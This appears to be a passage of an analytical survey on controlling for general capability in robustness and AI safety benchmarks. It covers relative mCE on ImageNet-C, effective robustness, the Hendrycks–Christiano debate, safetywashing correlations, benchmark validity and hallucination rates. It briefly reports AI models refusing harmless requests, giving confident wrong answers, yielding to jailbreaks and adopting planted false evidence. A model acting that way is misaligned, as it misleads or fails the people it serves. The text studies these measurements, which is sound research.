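Drenkow and colleagues counted the scores used in studies published up to July 2021. Of the 38 image classification studies in their review, 28 used ordinary accuracy, 7 used mCE, 2 used the share of clean accuracy that a model keeps, and 1 used another measure of precision. They give the formula for relative mCE but list no study that used it. At least two papers from 2019 do include relative mCE, so their search may have missed some papers, or their list may leave out secondary scores.

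Those two are *Introducing Graph Smoothness Loss for Training Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) and *PDA* (2019), a paper on data augmentation. Relative mCE also appears in later papers that propose training methods, such as *PDE+* (2023) and *DFM-X* (2023). But other researchers already left it out in 2019. In *AugMix* (2019), Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues define clean error and only absolute corruption scores. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports plain average error and mCE.

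Some researchers controlled for accuracy in other ways. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) includes the plain rise in error among its 23 metrics, without dividing it by AlexNet's. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022), which tests classifiers of tissue images, divides corrupted error by clean error and calls the result "relative corruption error." That name is easy to confuse with relative mCE, which has a different formula.

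The table compares these papers with four others, which the following paragraphs discuss. *Graphs for deep learning representations* is a thesis by Rosar Kos Lassance (2020). *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*, by Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020), presents a method for learning from unlabeled images. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* is by Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023). *Suppress and Diversify*, by Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), presents a training method.

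| Year | Source | Absolute score | Controlled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *Introducing Graph Smoothness Loss for Training Deep Learning Architectures* | mCE | Relative mCE |
| 2019 | *PDA* | mCE | Relative mCE |
| 2019 | Hendrycks and colleagues | Average error, mCE | None |
| 2020 | *CEB Improves Model Robustness* | Average error, mCE | None |
| 2020 | Rosar Kos Lassance | Average error | Relative mCE |
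| 2020 | Mitrovic and colleagues | mCE | Relative mCE |
| 2021 | Guo and colleagues | Average error | Average rise in error |
| 2022 | *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* | Average error | Corrupted error divided by clean error |
| 2023 | *PDE+* | Average accuracy, mCE | Relative mCE |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues, own tests | Corrupted accuracy, mCE | Relative mCE |
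| 2023 | *DFM-X* | mCE | Relative mCE |
| 2026 | Yang and colleagues | mCE | Drop in accuracy, in the analysis only |

These papers are not a random sample, so the number of rows of each kind doesn't show how common each practice was. They do show that papers didn't all switch from controlled to absolute scores at once. Hendrycks was first author on both *AugMix* and the paper that introduced relative mCE, yet he had left the score out of *AugMix* by December 2019, the year the final ImageNet-C paper came out.

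*AugMix* still lets readers separate robustness from clean accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues compare training methods on the same four architectures and treat clean error as the level that corrupted error should approach. On one of the four, a ResNeXt, their method lowered average error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 27.5 to 10.9 percent.

### Disagreement about the standard score

Relative mCE may have been standard within some research groups without being standard in the field. The best evidence that it was once the norm is Rosar Kos Lassance's thesis of October 2020, which calls it "the standard measure of robustness for this benchmark." The thesis gives the usual reason for preferring it, that a gain in robustness should not be a by-product of better performance on clean images. But six months later, *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* called mCE "the established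 performance metric" on ImageNet-C, which fits the leaderboard and the count by Drenkow and colleagues better.

The thesis also shows how relative mCE can mislead when it is the main score. Rosar Kos Lassance compares five networks on CIFAR-10, two of which limit how much a small change in a picture can affect the network's output. One of these, a Parseval network, mislabels 10.2 percent of clean pictures and 30.5 percent of corrupted ones. The other, L2NN, mislabels 20.9 and 28.5 percent. L2NN's error rate is only 2 points lower on corrupted pictures and about twice as high on clean ones, yet its relative mCE is 39, compared with 103 for the Parseval network. A reader who saw only the relative scores would probably not realize how similar the two networks' error rates are on corrupted pictures.

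Mitrovic and colleagues found a similar divergence with ReLIC, which trains a network to produce the same output for different versions of an unlabeled picture. A simple classifier trained on top of the network then assigns the labels. The table gives their results for versions of ResNet-50 as percentages. SimCLR and BYOL also learn from unlabeled pictures, and a target network is a slowly changing copy of the network, used to guide its training.

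| Method | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with labels | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| SimCLR | 87.5 | 111.9 |
| ReLIC | 76.4 | 87.7 |
| BYOL, with target network | 72.3 | 90.0 |
| ReLIC, with target network | 70.8 | 88.4 |

ReLIC and ordinary training have almost the same mCE, but their relative mCEs differ by more than 17 points. The main reason is clean accuracy, which is 70.3 percent for ReLIC and about 76 percent for the ordinary ResNet-50. Adding a target network to ReLIC raises its clean accuracy to 74.8 percent and improves its mCE by more than five points, but its relative mCE gets slightly worse. Mitrovic and colleagues discuss mCE in their text and report relative mCE only in the table. Focusing on mCE seems reasonable for someone deciding which version to use, but relative mCE is the clearest sign that ReLIC's robustness differs from that of an ordinary network.

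### When the backbone varies

Researchers who propose training methods often still use a fixed backbone, the main network on which a method builds. Wang and colleagues collected published ImageNet-C results for 25 methods, all using ResNet-50. Their table gives mCE for 18 methods and clean error for 19, and has no column for relative mCE. They complain that many papers don't follow a standard evaluation procedure, which makes the methods hard to compare.

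They then tested many backbones themselves and reported clean accuracy, corrupted accuracy, mCE and relative mCE together. This was useful because mCE and relative mCE sometimes disagree when the architecture varies. Their ResNet-50 has a better mCE than DenseNet-121 (68.0 against 72.1 percent) but a worse relative mCE (98.3 against 93.2). This ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 80.1 percent, about four points higher than the one in the 2019 results, where DenseNet-121 beat ResNet-50 on both scores.

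Other comparisons of different backbones, such as RobustBench's corruption table, use only absolute scores. Guo and colleagues criticized RobustBench in 2021 for using accuracy as its only metric, arguing that accuracy reveals too little about a model's weaknesses. They did not argue specifically for subtracting clean accuracy.

*DINOv2* and *DINOv3* likewise compare models by mCE, although those models also differ in size and training data.

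Yang and colleagues propose a method that favors the parts of a network whose internal signals change least when a picture is corrupted. They test it on backbones ranging from the small MobileNetV2 to the much larger ConvNeXt, comparing each network with the same network trained without the method. Their results table lists clean accuracy next to mCE on ImageNet-C and three other corrupted test sets, along with the average of the four mCEs.

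Their results are much easier to interpret because the table includes clean accuracy. On ResNet-50, the method lowers ImageNet-C mCE from 76.7 to 72.4 percent but also lowers clean accuracy from 75.7 to 74.5 percent. When mCE is converted to plain error as before, the drop from clean to corrupted accuracy shrinks by about 4.6 points, and roughly a quarter of that comes from the loss of clean accuracy. On VGG-19, clean accuracy rises by 2 points and mCE improves by 1.9, so the drop widens by about half a point even though the network is more accurate on both clean and corrupted images.

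Yang and colleagues also compare parts of a network by their "robustness gap," which is accuracy on clean pictures minus accuracy on corrupted ones. They cite the 2020 study by Taori and colleagues and the 2022 study of CLIP's training data for this measure, but both of those studies use effective robustness, which compares accuracy with a fitted trend.

### The spread of effective robustness

Many papers on corruptions did not use a controlled score, but research on CLIP moved toward using one. OpenAI's 2021 paper on CLIP, the 2022 study of its training data and the 2023 paper by Shi and colleagues all used effective robustness. These researchers were asking why a model did well, and they had no equivalent of the ResNet-50 rule, because CLIP and an ImageNet classifier differ in training data and method even when they share an architecture.

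### Object detectors and altered prompts

Object detection researchers have used a score that controls for clean performance alongside an absolute one since at least 2019, when Michaelis and colleagues proposed reporting a detector's average performance on corrupted images both directly and as a share of its performance on clean images. If an older detector scores 40 on clean images and 20 on corrupted ones, and a new one scores 50 and 25, the first measure rises by 5 points while the second stays at 50 percent. Reporting both shows that the new detector is more accurate but loses the same fraction of its performance when images are corrupted.

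Detection research in the 2020s still controls for accuracy in more than one way. *Robust Onion* (2026) reports the share of accuracy that a detector keeps, and *DINOv3* reports effective robustness on COCO-O next to the plain score.

Tests of language models adopted a similar division. PromptBench, a 2023 benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, measures how much worse a model does when someone alters the instructions in its prompt, for example by adding typing errors or replacing words with synonyms. Many of the changes come from attacks that search for wording that hurts the model, so they aren't corruptions in the sense used for ImageNet-C. The main score is the performance drop rate,

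$$\text{PDR} = 1 - \frac{\text{score with the altered prompt}}{\text{score with the original prompt}}.$$

Like the other scores that divide by clean accuracy, it gives the share of the original score that the model loses.

Benchmarks from 2026 vary in what they report. *BRUCE* and *VLM-RobustBench* both test models that answer questions about pictures. *BRUCE* reports the share of accuracy lost, while *VLM-RobustBench* reports a version of mCE and drop-based scores. *DRNOISE* tests research agents, which are AI systems that look up evidence before answering, by planting a false answer in the evidence they find. It reports accuracy with and without the misleading evidence, and a score called conditional deference.

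Conditional deference is the share of tasks on which an agent gives the planted answer when misleading evidence is present, counting only tasks it answers correctly without that evidence. An agent that gets 80 of 100 tasks right at first and then adopts the planted answer on 20 of those 80 has a conditional deference of 25 percent. Any other wrong answer lowers accuracy but doesn't count as deference. The score therefore separates adopting the planted answer from making unrelated mistakes, whereas a simple drop in accuracy combines the two.

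This is another way to control for ordinary accuracy, because tasks that an agent can't do don't count. But each agent is then scored on its own set of tasks. An agent that solved only 20 tasks at the start probably solved mostly easy ones, so its deference rate may not be comparable with that of an agent that solved 80. Its rate is also much less precise, since each of the 20 tasks changes it by 5 percentage points. *DRNOISE* recommends reading the rate together with clean accuracy and the number of tasks behind it.

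### Why absolute scores became prominent

Researchers rarely explain why they leave a score out. *AugMix* defines its metrics without mentioning relative mCE, so we can only infer why Hendrycks and colleagues dropped it. Four explanations seem plausible at first, but some are better supported than others.

Perhaps one number is easier to report and rank. This is an inference, though a reasonable one for leaderboards. Saving effort is a less convincing explanation, because anyone who has calculated mCE and clean error can quickly calculate relative mCE from the same results. Readers may also find mCE easier to interpret, since a lower value always means fewer errors, weighted by corruption, while relative mCE can improve because clean accuracy got worse.

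The decline of fixed backbones is partly documented. The ImageNet-C leaderboard allowed only one architecture, whereas RobustBench and the DINO papers compare very different networks. But the 25 results that Wang and colleagues collected all use ResNet-50, and in 2026 Yang and colleagues still compared each backbone with itself. Fixed backbones seem to have fallen out of use mainly in comparisons of large models. This removed a form of control from those comparisons, but it doesn't explain why their makers didn't add another. When backbones vary, a controlled score becomes more useful for measuring a method's contribution.

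An absolute score also avoids having to choose a reference accuracy. Shi and colleagues documented how much that choice matters for models trained on web data, but the claim that this difficulty led anyone to prefer absolute scores is an inference. The timing also fits it poorly, because *AugMix* left out relative mCE more than a year before CLIP appeared, when ImageNet accuracy was the obvious reference. After CLIP made the choice difficult, several researchers responded by studying effective robustness more closely.

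Scaling improves absolute scores, but that is the least convincing explanation for why developers of large models report them. Large falls in mCE as models have grown are well documented, though Wang and colleagues found only small further gains beyond about 100 million parameters in the 35 backbones they compared. But a score that controls for accuracy would often have looked good too. DINOv3's error rises by only about 4 percentage points from clean to corrupted pictures, while AlexNet's rises by 35. That gives DINOv3 a relative mCE of roughly 11 percent, which is even better than its mCE of 19.6. A developer who wanted the most flattering number would therefore have had good reason to report relative mCE.

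Habit probably explains more than any of these. A researcher with a new method needs to compare it with published results, and the original ImageNet-C table and the leaderboard both gave clean error and mCE. Hendrycks and colleagues write that they "follow the convention" of dividing ImageNet errors by AlexNet's, and *CEB Improves Model Robustness* takes its AlexNet figures from an earlier paper for the same calculation. No source shows that habit kept relative mCE secondary, but the timing fits, because mCE was more prominent from the first draft in 2018.

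## When safety scores rise with general capability

Besides testing how well image classifiers handle noise, fog and blur, AI safety researchers test whether language models repeat falsehoods, help people build weapons, or sound more confident than they should. A more capable model often does better on these tests without any work on safety, just as a more accurate classifier usually makes fewer mistakes on foggy pictures. A company can present the gain from a larger model as progress on safety, a practice that critics call safetywashing.

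Some AI safety researchers want to discount the part of a safety score that general capability explains. Others go further and want safety research to avoid raising capability at all.

### Progress along the trend and above it

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, argue that a more intelligent model avoids more accidents but can also do more damage if someone uses it for harmful ends. So if a method raises a safety score by making the model more capable, its effect on overall risk is unclear. They call a capability gain that is a side effect of safety work a "capabilities externality."

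Hendrycks and Mazeika's main example is anomaly detection, in which a model has to recognize inputs unlike its training data. They plot ImageNet accuracy against anomaly-detection performance and show that the two rise together among ordinary classifiers. A method that only raises accuracy moves a classifier along this trend, so it detects anomalies no better than expected for its accuracy. Other methods improve detection while barely changing accuracy, which puts the classifier above the trend. Hendrycks and Mazeika count only the second kind of method as differential progress on safety.

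Suppose that among ordinary classifiers, each extra point of accuracy comes with one extra point on a detection score. Three changes to a classifier could then all raise its detection score from 80 to 85:

| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | Detection score | Points above the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76 | 80 | 0 |
| Better detection only | 76 | 85 | 5 |
| Higher accuracy only | 81 | 85 | 0 |
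| Some of each | 78 | 85 | 3 |

The last column is calculated like effective robustness. Hendrycks and Mazeika propose two standards, and the classifier in the last row meets only the weaker one. The weaker standard is to improve the balance between safety and capability, which this classifier does. The stricter one is to avoid capabilities externalities, which it fails to do because its accuracy rose by two points. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend the stricter standard to researchers who want to be especially cautious.

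They think some popular safety goals are likely to fail this test. Training a model to satisfy its users tends to make it more capable, because users prefer smarter models. Truthfulness combines accuracy, calibration (reporting the right amount of confidence) and honesty, and accuracy is a capability. They therefore suggest working on calibration and honesty directly.

One objection is that researchers need more capable models to study some long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems don't require them, and that the rest of the field will advance capability anyway.

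### Should safety researchers avoid useful work?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who did early work on training models with human feedback, debated the stricter standard with Hendrycks online after ChatGPT came out.

In response to the claim that progress in capability has also made AI systems safer, Christiano accepts part of the case for controlling for capability. He worries most about AI systems that try to cause harm. For that risk, he thinks the relevant question is how safe systems are at a given level of capability, and that reaching that level sooner doesn't help. He agrees that smarter systems make fewer dangerous mistakes, such as crashing a car, but considers such mistakes a small part of the potential harm.

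However, he rejects the idea that safety researchers should avoid work that also improves capability. His main examples are robustness and training on human feedback. He argues that avoiding such work would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays in the adoption of AI.

Hendrycks replied that many topics improve safety without improving ordinary accuracy. He listed most research on adversarial robustness, along with transparency, anomaly detection, honesty, and the detection of hidden behaviors planted in a model. He agreed that the goal is a better balance between safety and capability. But he doesn't trust researchers to judge that balance well when they face competition and strong incentives to build more powerful models, so he considers a rule of minimal externalities safer in practice. He blamed InstructGPT, which an alignment team built using human feedback,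 for making ChatGPT arrive much earlier and drawing billions of dollars into AI.

Christiano doubted that useful safety work could pass this test. Unreliability keeps companies from using AI in many products, so robustness research that works in practice will make those products more valuable. He made the same point about honesty, since confident false statements are a major obstacle to deployment.

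He also wanted to compare quantities. If a project produces $S$ units of safety and speeds up AI by $C$ units, its value is roughly

$$S - X\,C,$$

where $X$ is the amount of safety worth giving up to avoid one unit of acceleration. Christiano would prefer a project with 10 units of safety and 1 of capability to one with 1 unit of safety and none of capability. By this formula he is right unless $X$ is greater than 9.

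He thinks the acceleration is small. His rough estimate is that if a tenth of all researchers worked on safety without worrying about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent. He blames the excitement over ChatGPT mainly on how OpenAI released it, and notes that Anthropic had trained a very similar system earlier and used it for research without publicity. He is more sympathetic to a narrower rule against building larger models just to study their dangers sooner, because building them raises capability deliberately and much of the research can wait.

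Hendrycks answered that general capability is narrower than commercial value. A safer product may sell better, but he considers this effect very small compared with that of work that makes models more intelligent. He also thinks general capability can be measured, and in computer vision he would use ImageNet accuracy because it predicts performance on many other tasks. Adversarial robustness research usually lowers ImageNet accuracy. If it ever became the best way to raise it, he thinks other researchers would rush to do it and safety researchers should move on to other work.

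This distinction answers the claim that everything useful counts as a capability, but not Christiano's objection about cost. Measuring a method's effect on ImageNet accuracy gives a rough idea of $C$ and no information about $X$. Hendrycks's definition of general capabilities also isn't especially narrow, since it includes helpfulness and following clear instructions, which are much of what customers pay for.

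### Measuring how closely safety scores follow capability

Two years after his paper with Mazeika, Hendrycks and a larger group tested many safety benchmarks for this problem. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used the following method:

1. Collect the scores of many language models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. Arrange them in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark.
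2. Rescale each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. Find the table's first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. Each model's total under these weights is its capability score.
4. Orient each safety benchmark so that higher means safer, and calculate the rank correlation between its scores and the capability scores.

If $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled score on benchmark $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight that the first principal component gives to that benchmark, then

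$$\text{capability score}_i = \sum_j w_j B_{ij}.$$

The study covers 27 base models, trained only to predict text, and 26 chat models, trained further to follow instructions. The single capability score accounts for 78 percent of the variation in capability results among base models and 71 percent among chat models. Among chat models, capability benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so Ren and colleagues regard a safety benchmark that correlates about as strongly with capability as hardly distinct from a capability benchmark. They call a correlation below 0.40 low.

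| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Everyday moral judgments | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| ANLI | Questions written to fool older models | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| HarmBench, machine-generated suffixes | Resisting jailbreaks | −0.28 | −0.62 |
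| HarmBench, human-written prompts | Resisting jailbreaks | −0.31 | −0.79 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.89 | −0.91 |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. Scores on about half of the benchmarks examined were closely correlated with general capability.

How closely robustness scores track general capability depends on the kind of test. AdvGLUE adds typing errors, paraphrases and other changes to an ordinary language test, but its correlation with capability is 0.66, slightly higher than the 0.62 for the unaltered questions. In vision, ImageNet accuracy has a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Among adversarially trained networks, its correlation with robustness to attacks computed against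 each classifier is −0.42. Ren and colleagues argue that these differences are too hard to predict by reasoning alone, so designers of safety benchmarks should measure and report the correlation.

The paper describes results for base models as generally similar to those for chat models. They are similar for truthfulness but not for jailbreaks, where the correlation between capability and safety scores on human-written prompts is far more negative among base models. Base models haven't been trained to refuse requests, so the more capable ones may give better help with harmful tasks.

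Ren and colleagues prefer to choose benchmarks that follow capability less closely, rather than subtract a trend from each model's safety score as effective robustness does. This avoids arguments about how to calculate the adjustment, but it discards a correlated benchmark entirely, even if some models score well above the trend on it.

### Two measures of calibration

Calibration shows how much the choice of score can matter. A model is well calibrated if its reported confidence matches how often it is right, so that it correctly answers 70 percent of the questions where it reports 70 percent confidence.

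One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the probabilities a model reports and what turns out to be true. Lower is better. If $c$ is the model's confidence in its chosen answer and $p(c)$ is the share of such answers that are right, the Brier score for those answers splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p(c)-c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p(c)\,(1-p(c))\big].$$

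The Brier score is the sum of two parts: calibration error and refinement, which shrinks as the model's answers become more reliably right. Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error leaves out refinement because it is the square root of the first part only.

Suppose one model is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. Another model is right 90 percent of the time and always reports 80 percent confidence. Its RMS calibration error is 10 percentage points, but its Brier score is 0.10. Lower is better on both metrics, so the more accurate model has the better Brier score despite its worse calibration.

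In practice, the Brier score also tracked accuracy much more closely than RMS calibration error did. Ren and colleagues reversed both measures so that higher is better, then correlated each with accuracy. Among chat models on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the correlation was 0.96 for the Brier score and 0.20 for RMS calibration error. On ImageNet, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.15.

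The difference is smaller on other tests. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the correlation for RMS calibration error was 0.48 among chat models, above the study's limit for a low correlation. It fell to −0.07 after the researchers rescaled each model's confidence to fit the data. So removing accuracy from the formula greatly weakened the relationship but didn't always eliminate it.

A model can also get the best possible RMS calibration error without knowing anything. For example, a model that guesses at random on four-option questions and always reports 25 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated.

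Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can work well for comparing calibration methods on a single model. But they don't expect people to limit it to that use once a benchmark becomes popular, and they cite research on corruption robustness as a warning. They say early researchers proposed metrics that controlled for capability, and later work drifted away from them. The history only partly supports this, since relative mCE was always a secondary score and the later work they cite, OpenAI's 2021 paper on CLIP, relied on effective robustness.

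### What a correlation across models can show

A high correlation means that more capable models tend to have better safety scores. It doesn't measure either the total or the direct effect of applying a particular safety method to one of them.

A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post summarizing the study, pointed out that newer models are usually more capable and have also had more safety training, which alone could produce a correlation between capability and safety scores. If developers began removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the strongly negative correlation for WMDP could become positive without any change to the benchmark. A co-author of the study agreed that the correlations aren't causal and depend on which models and capability tests are included, but defended them as a starting point for predicting which safety problems will persist as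 models grow.

Another commenter asked what the study meant by the "slope" of a benchmark, and suggested reporting either the slope alone or the correlation together with how much scores vary across models. The variation matters because a score can follow capability closely while hardly changing. Suppose a safety score rises with each more capable model, but only from 50.0 to 50.5 overall. Its rank correlation with capability would be 1, but a safety method that added 10 points would still be easy to distinguish from a gain in capability. One of the study's authors agreed that a benchmark with so little variation is usually less open to safetywashing.

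*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested 10 leading models in 10 languages. Across the 100 model-language pairs, accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU had a correlation of 0.84 with the benchmark's score for cultural sensitivity. The correlation fell to 0.23 after the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average. General language ability therefore explains little about why a particular model does unusually well in a particular language. But subtracting each model's average also removes the differences in capability between models, so the result doesn't contradict Ren and colleagues.

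Low correlations are harder to interpret than high ones. With 26 chat models, a rank correlation of 0.20 has a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.55, so a benchmark that appears unrelated to capability may be moderately correlated with it. A correlation of 0.81 has a narrower interval, about 0.6 to 0.9. Both intervals are calculated as if the models were independent, but 8 of the 26 come from one family, Qwen1.5, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

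A low correlation with capability may also mean that a benchmark is a poor test. Random scores would have a correlation of about zero, and noise lowers the observed correlation of a benchmark that does measure capability. Suppose a benchmark's true correlation with capability is 0.8, but its results are so noisy that two runs on the same models have a correlation of only 0.2. The observed correlation with capability would be about 0.8 × √0.2, or 0.36, which Ren and colleagues would classify as low. They acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

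*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and LMArena rating, a measure of how much people prefer a model's answers. It concludes that making models smarter does not by itself make them safer. Averaging scores over three runs reduces the noise, but the correlation doesn't show whether the test predicts dangerous behavior in the real world.

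A benchmark that correlates closely with general capability can still measure a real hazard. False medical answers hurt people whether the cause is a lack of general knowledge or a specific tendency to repeat popular myths. The stronger reply from Ren and colleagues is that if capable models will make fewer such errors anyway, safety researchers can leave the problem to others. This is a form of the attribution argument, and it doesn't mean that a hospital should ignore the error rate. The post makes a similar allowance for diagnostic benchmarks, which check whether a model has reached some threshold, and criticizes only benchmarks that researchers try to optimize.

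### Do safety benchmarks measure what they claim to?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. About 78 percent of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as the definition of "harmlessness" is. Only 53 percent of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

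Bean and colleagues recommend that if a benchmark requires knowledge it isn't meant to measure, researchers test that knowledge separately and adjust the score. This control is narrower than subtracting general capability, because researchers first have to decide which abilities are irrelevant. Knowledge is irrelevant to a test of whether a model flatters its users, but is hard to call irrelevant to a test of whether its answers are true.

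Psychologists usually check whether tests of the same property agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other properties (discriminant validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues applied this approach to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them safety benchmarks, in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). They excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems.

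Their results partly confirm those of Ren and colleagues. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more strongly related to capability tests than to other tests of the same safety property. For example, accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, was more closely related to scores on reasoning benchmarks than to scores on other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't contain the answer. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new models.

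Desai and colleagues ignore the sign of a correlation when they assess discriminant validity, which changes how one should read WMDP. More capable models score worse on WMDP, so Ren and colleagues consider it resistant to safetywashing. But its scores correlate with capability at least as strongly as TruthfulQA's, in the opposite direction. WMDP mostly measures scientific and technical knowledge, although that knowledge may be the hazard one wants to track.

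Refusal tests, by contrast, seem to measure something other than general capability. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, and Desai and colleagues needed separate underlying traits to predict the two kinds of result well.

In one analysis, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Jailbreak tests might therefore look independent of capability partly because a language model grades their free-form answers, while many capability tests use multiple-choice questions. Format can't be the whole explanation, because a language model also grades MT-Bench, whose correlation with capability was 0.79.

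*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines tests for AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. In one of these tests, R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' behavior as safe or unsafe. The official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. Across 20 models, F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76. Specificity, the share of safe records that the model labels safe, correlated with MMLU at only 0.16 on the same data.

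Neither F1 nor specificity is enough alone. A program that always answers "unsafe" would get an F1 of 0.69, higher than five of 21 real models, and one that always answers "safe" would have perfect specificity. The scores' correlations with MMLU were also unstable in small samples. Specificity had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU among the first nine models tested, so a researcher who stopped there would have concluded that specificity mostly measured capability.

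Still, Wang and colleagues found that safety scores held useful information after controlling for knowledge, measured by MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Across 19 models, AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, had an adjusted correlation of 0.72 with a separate jailbreak test. When the researchers resampled the companies that made the models, the 95 percent interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so their agreement is a sign of convergent validity but not of safety in general.

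AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score but the second-lowest GPQA score of the 18 models in the main comparison. Some of its apparent safety may be incompetence, which is another reason to report capability alongside the safety score.

None of these correlations measures how much harm a model would cause. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates. In one example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 percent of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1 percent of hateful or toxic ones, so it failed about twice as often on the hateful or toxic prompts. Such requests were also more common in real conversations, so Yu and colleagues estimate that failures on them would occur more than six times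 as often as failures on self-harm requests.

### Counting wrong guesses

A newer benchmark builds its control for accuracy into the formula. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, gave language models 6,000 difficult factual questions without access to search or other tools, and told them to answer only when confident. A model's answer could be correct, partly correct or incorrect, or it could decline to answer. Writing $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ for the number of each, they define

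$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

This rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none. Conditional deference also scores a model on only some of the tasks, but it uses the ones the model can do.

The benchmark's main score, the Omniscience Index, is an absolute measure. It is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The table shows four models from the November 2025 results, with some figures calculated from the published ones.

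| Model | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 49 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 64 | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 26 | about −6 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 39 | 49 | 81 | about −10 |

GPT-5 ties for the highest accuracy of the four models but has the highest hallucination rate. Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest accuracy and the lowest hallucination rate.

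Jackson and colleagues also compared the Omniscience Index with their company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests of general ability. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the Intelligence Index but poorly on the Omniscience Index because they guessed so often. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that ranks below the leading ones on many general tests, did well on the Omniscience Index. The two rankings can therefore differ, but these examples don't establish how strongly the indexes are related across all 36 models tested.

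Like the goldfish program, a model that declined every question would get a perfect controlled score, in this case a hallucination rate of zero. Its Omniscience Index would also be zero, which would have placed it fourth out of 36. No real model came close to declining every question, and the most cautious one attempted 42 percent of them.

As with conditional deference, each model's rate covers a different set of questions. GPT-5's rate covers only the 61 percent that it failed to answer correctly, while Claude 4.5 Haiku's covers 84 percent, probably including some easier questions. The two rates therefore aren't strictly comparable.

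If a wrong answer does $w$ times as much harm as a right answer does good, a model's value to a user is proportional to $c - wi$, where $c$ is the share of questions it answers correctly and $i$ is the share it answers incorrectly. Claude 4.5 Haiku is then better than Claude 4.1 Opus only when $w$ is greater than about 2, and at that point asking either model questions this hard does more harm than good. Haiku's caution is more valuable if declining to answer leads to a search for the right answer, a use that Jackson and colleagues suggest for models with low accuracy and low hallucination rates.
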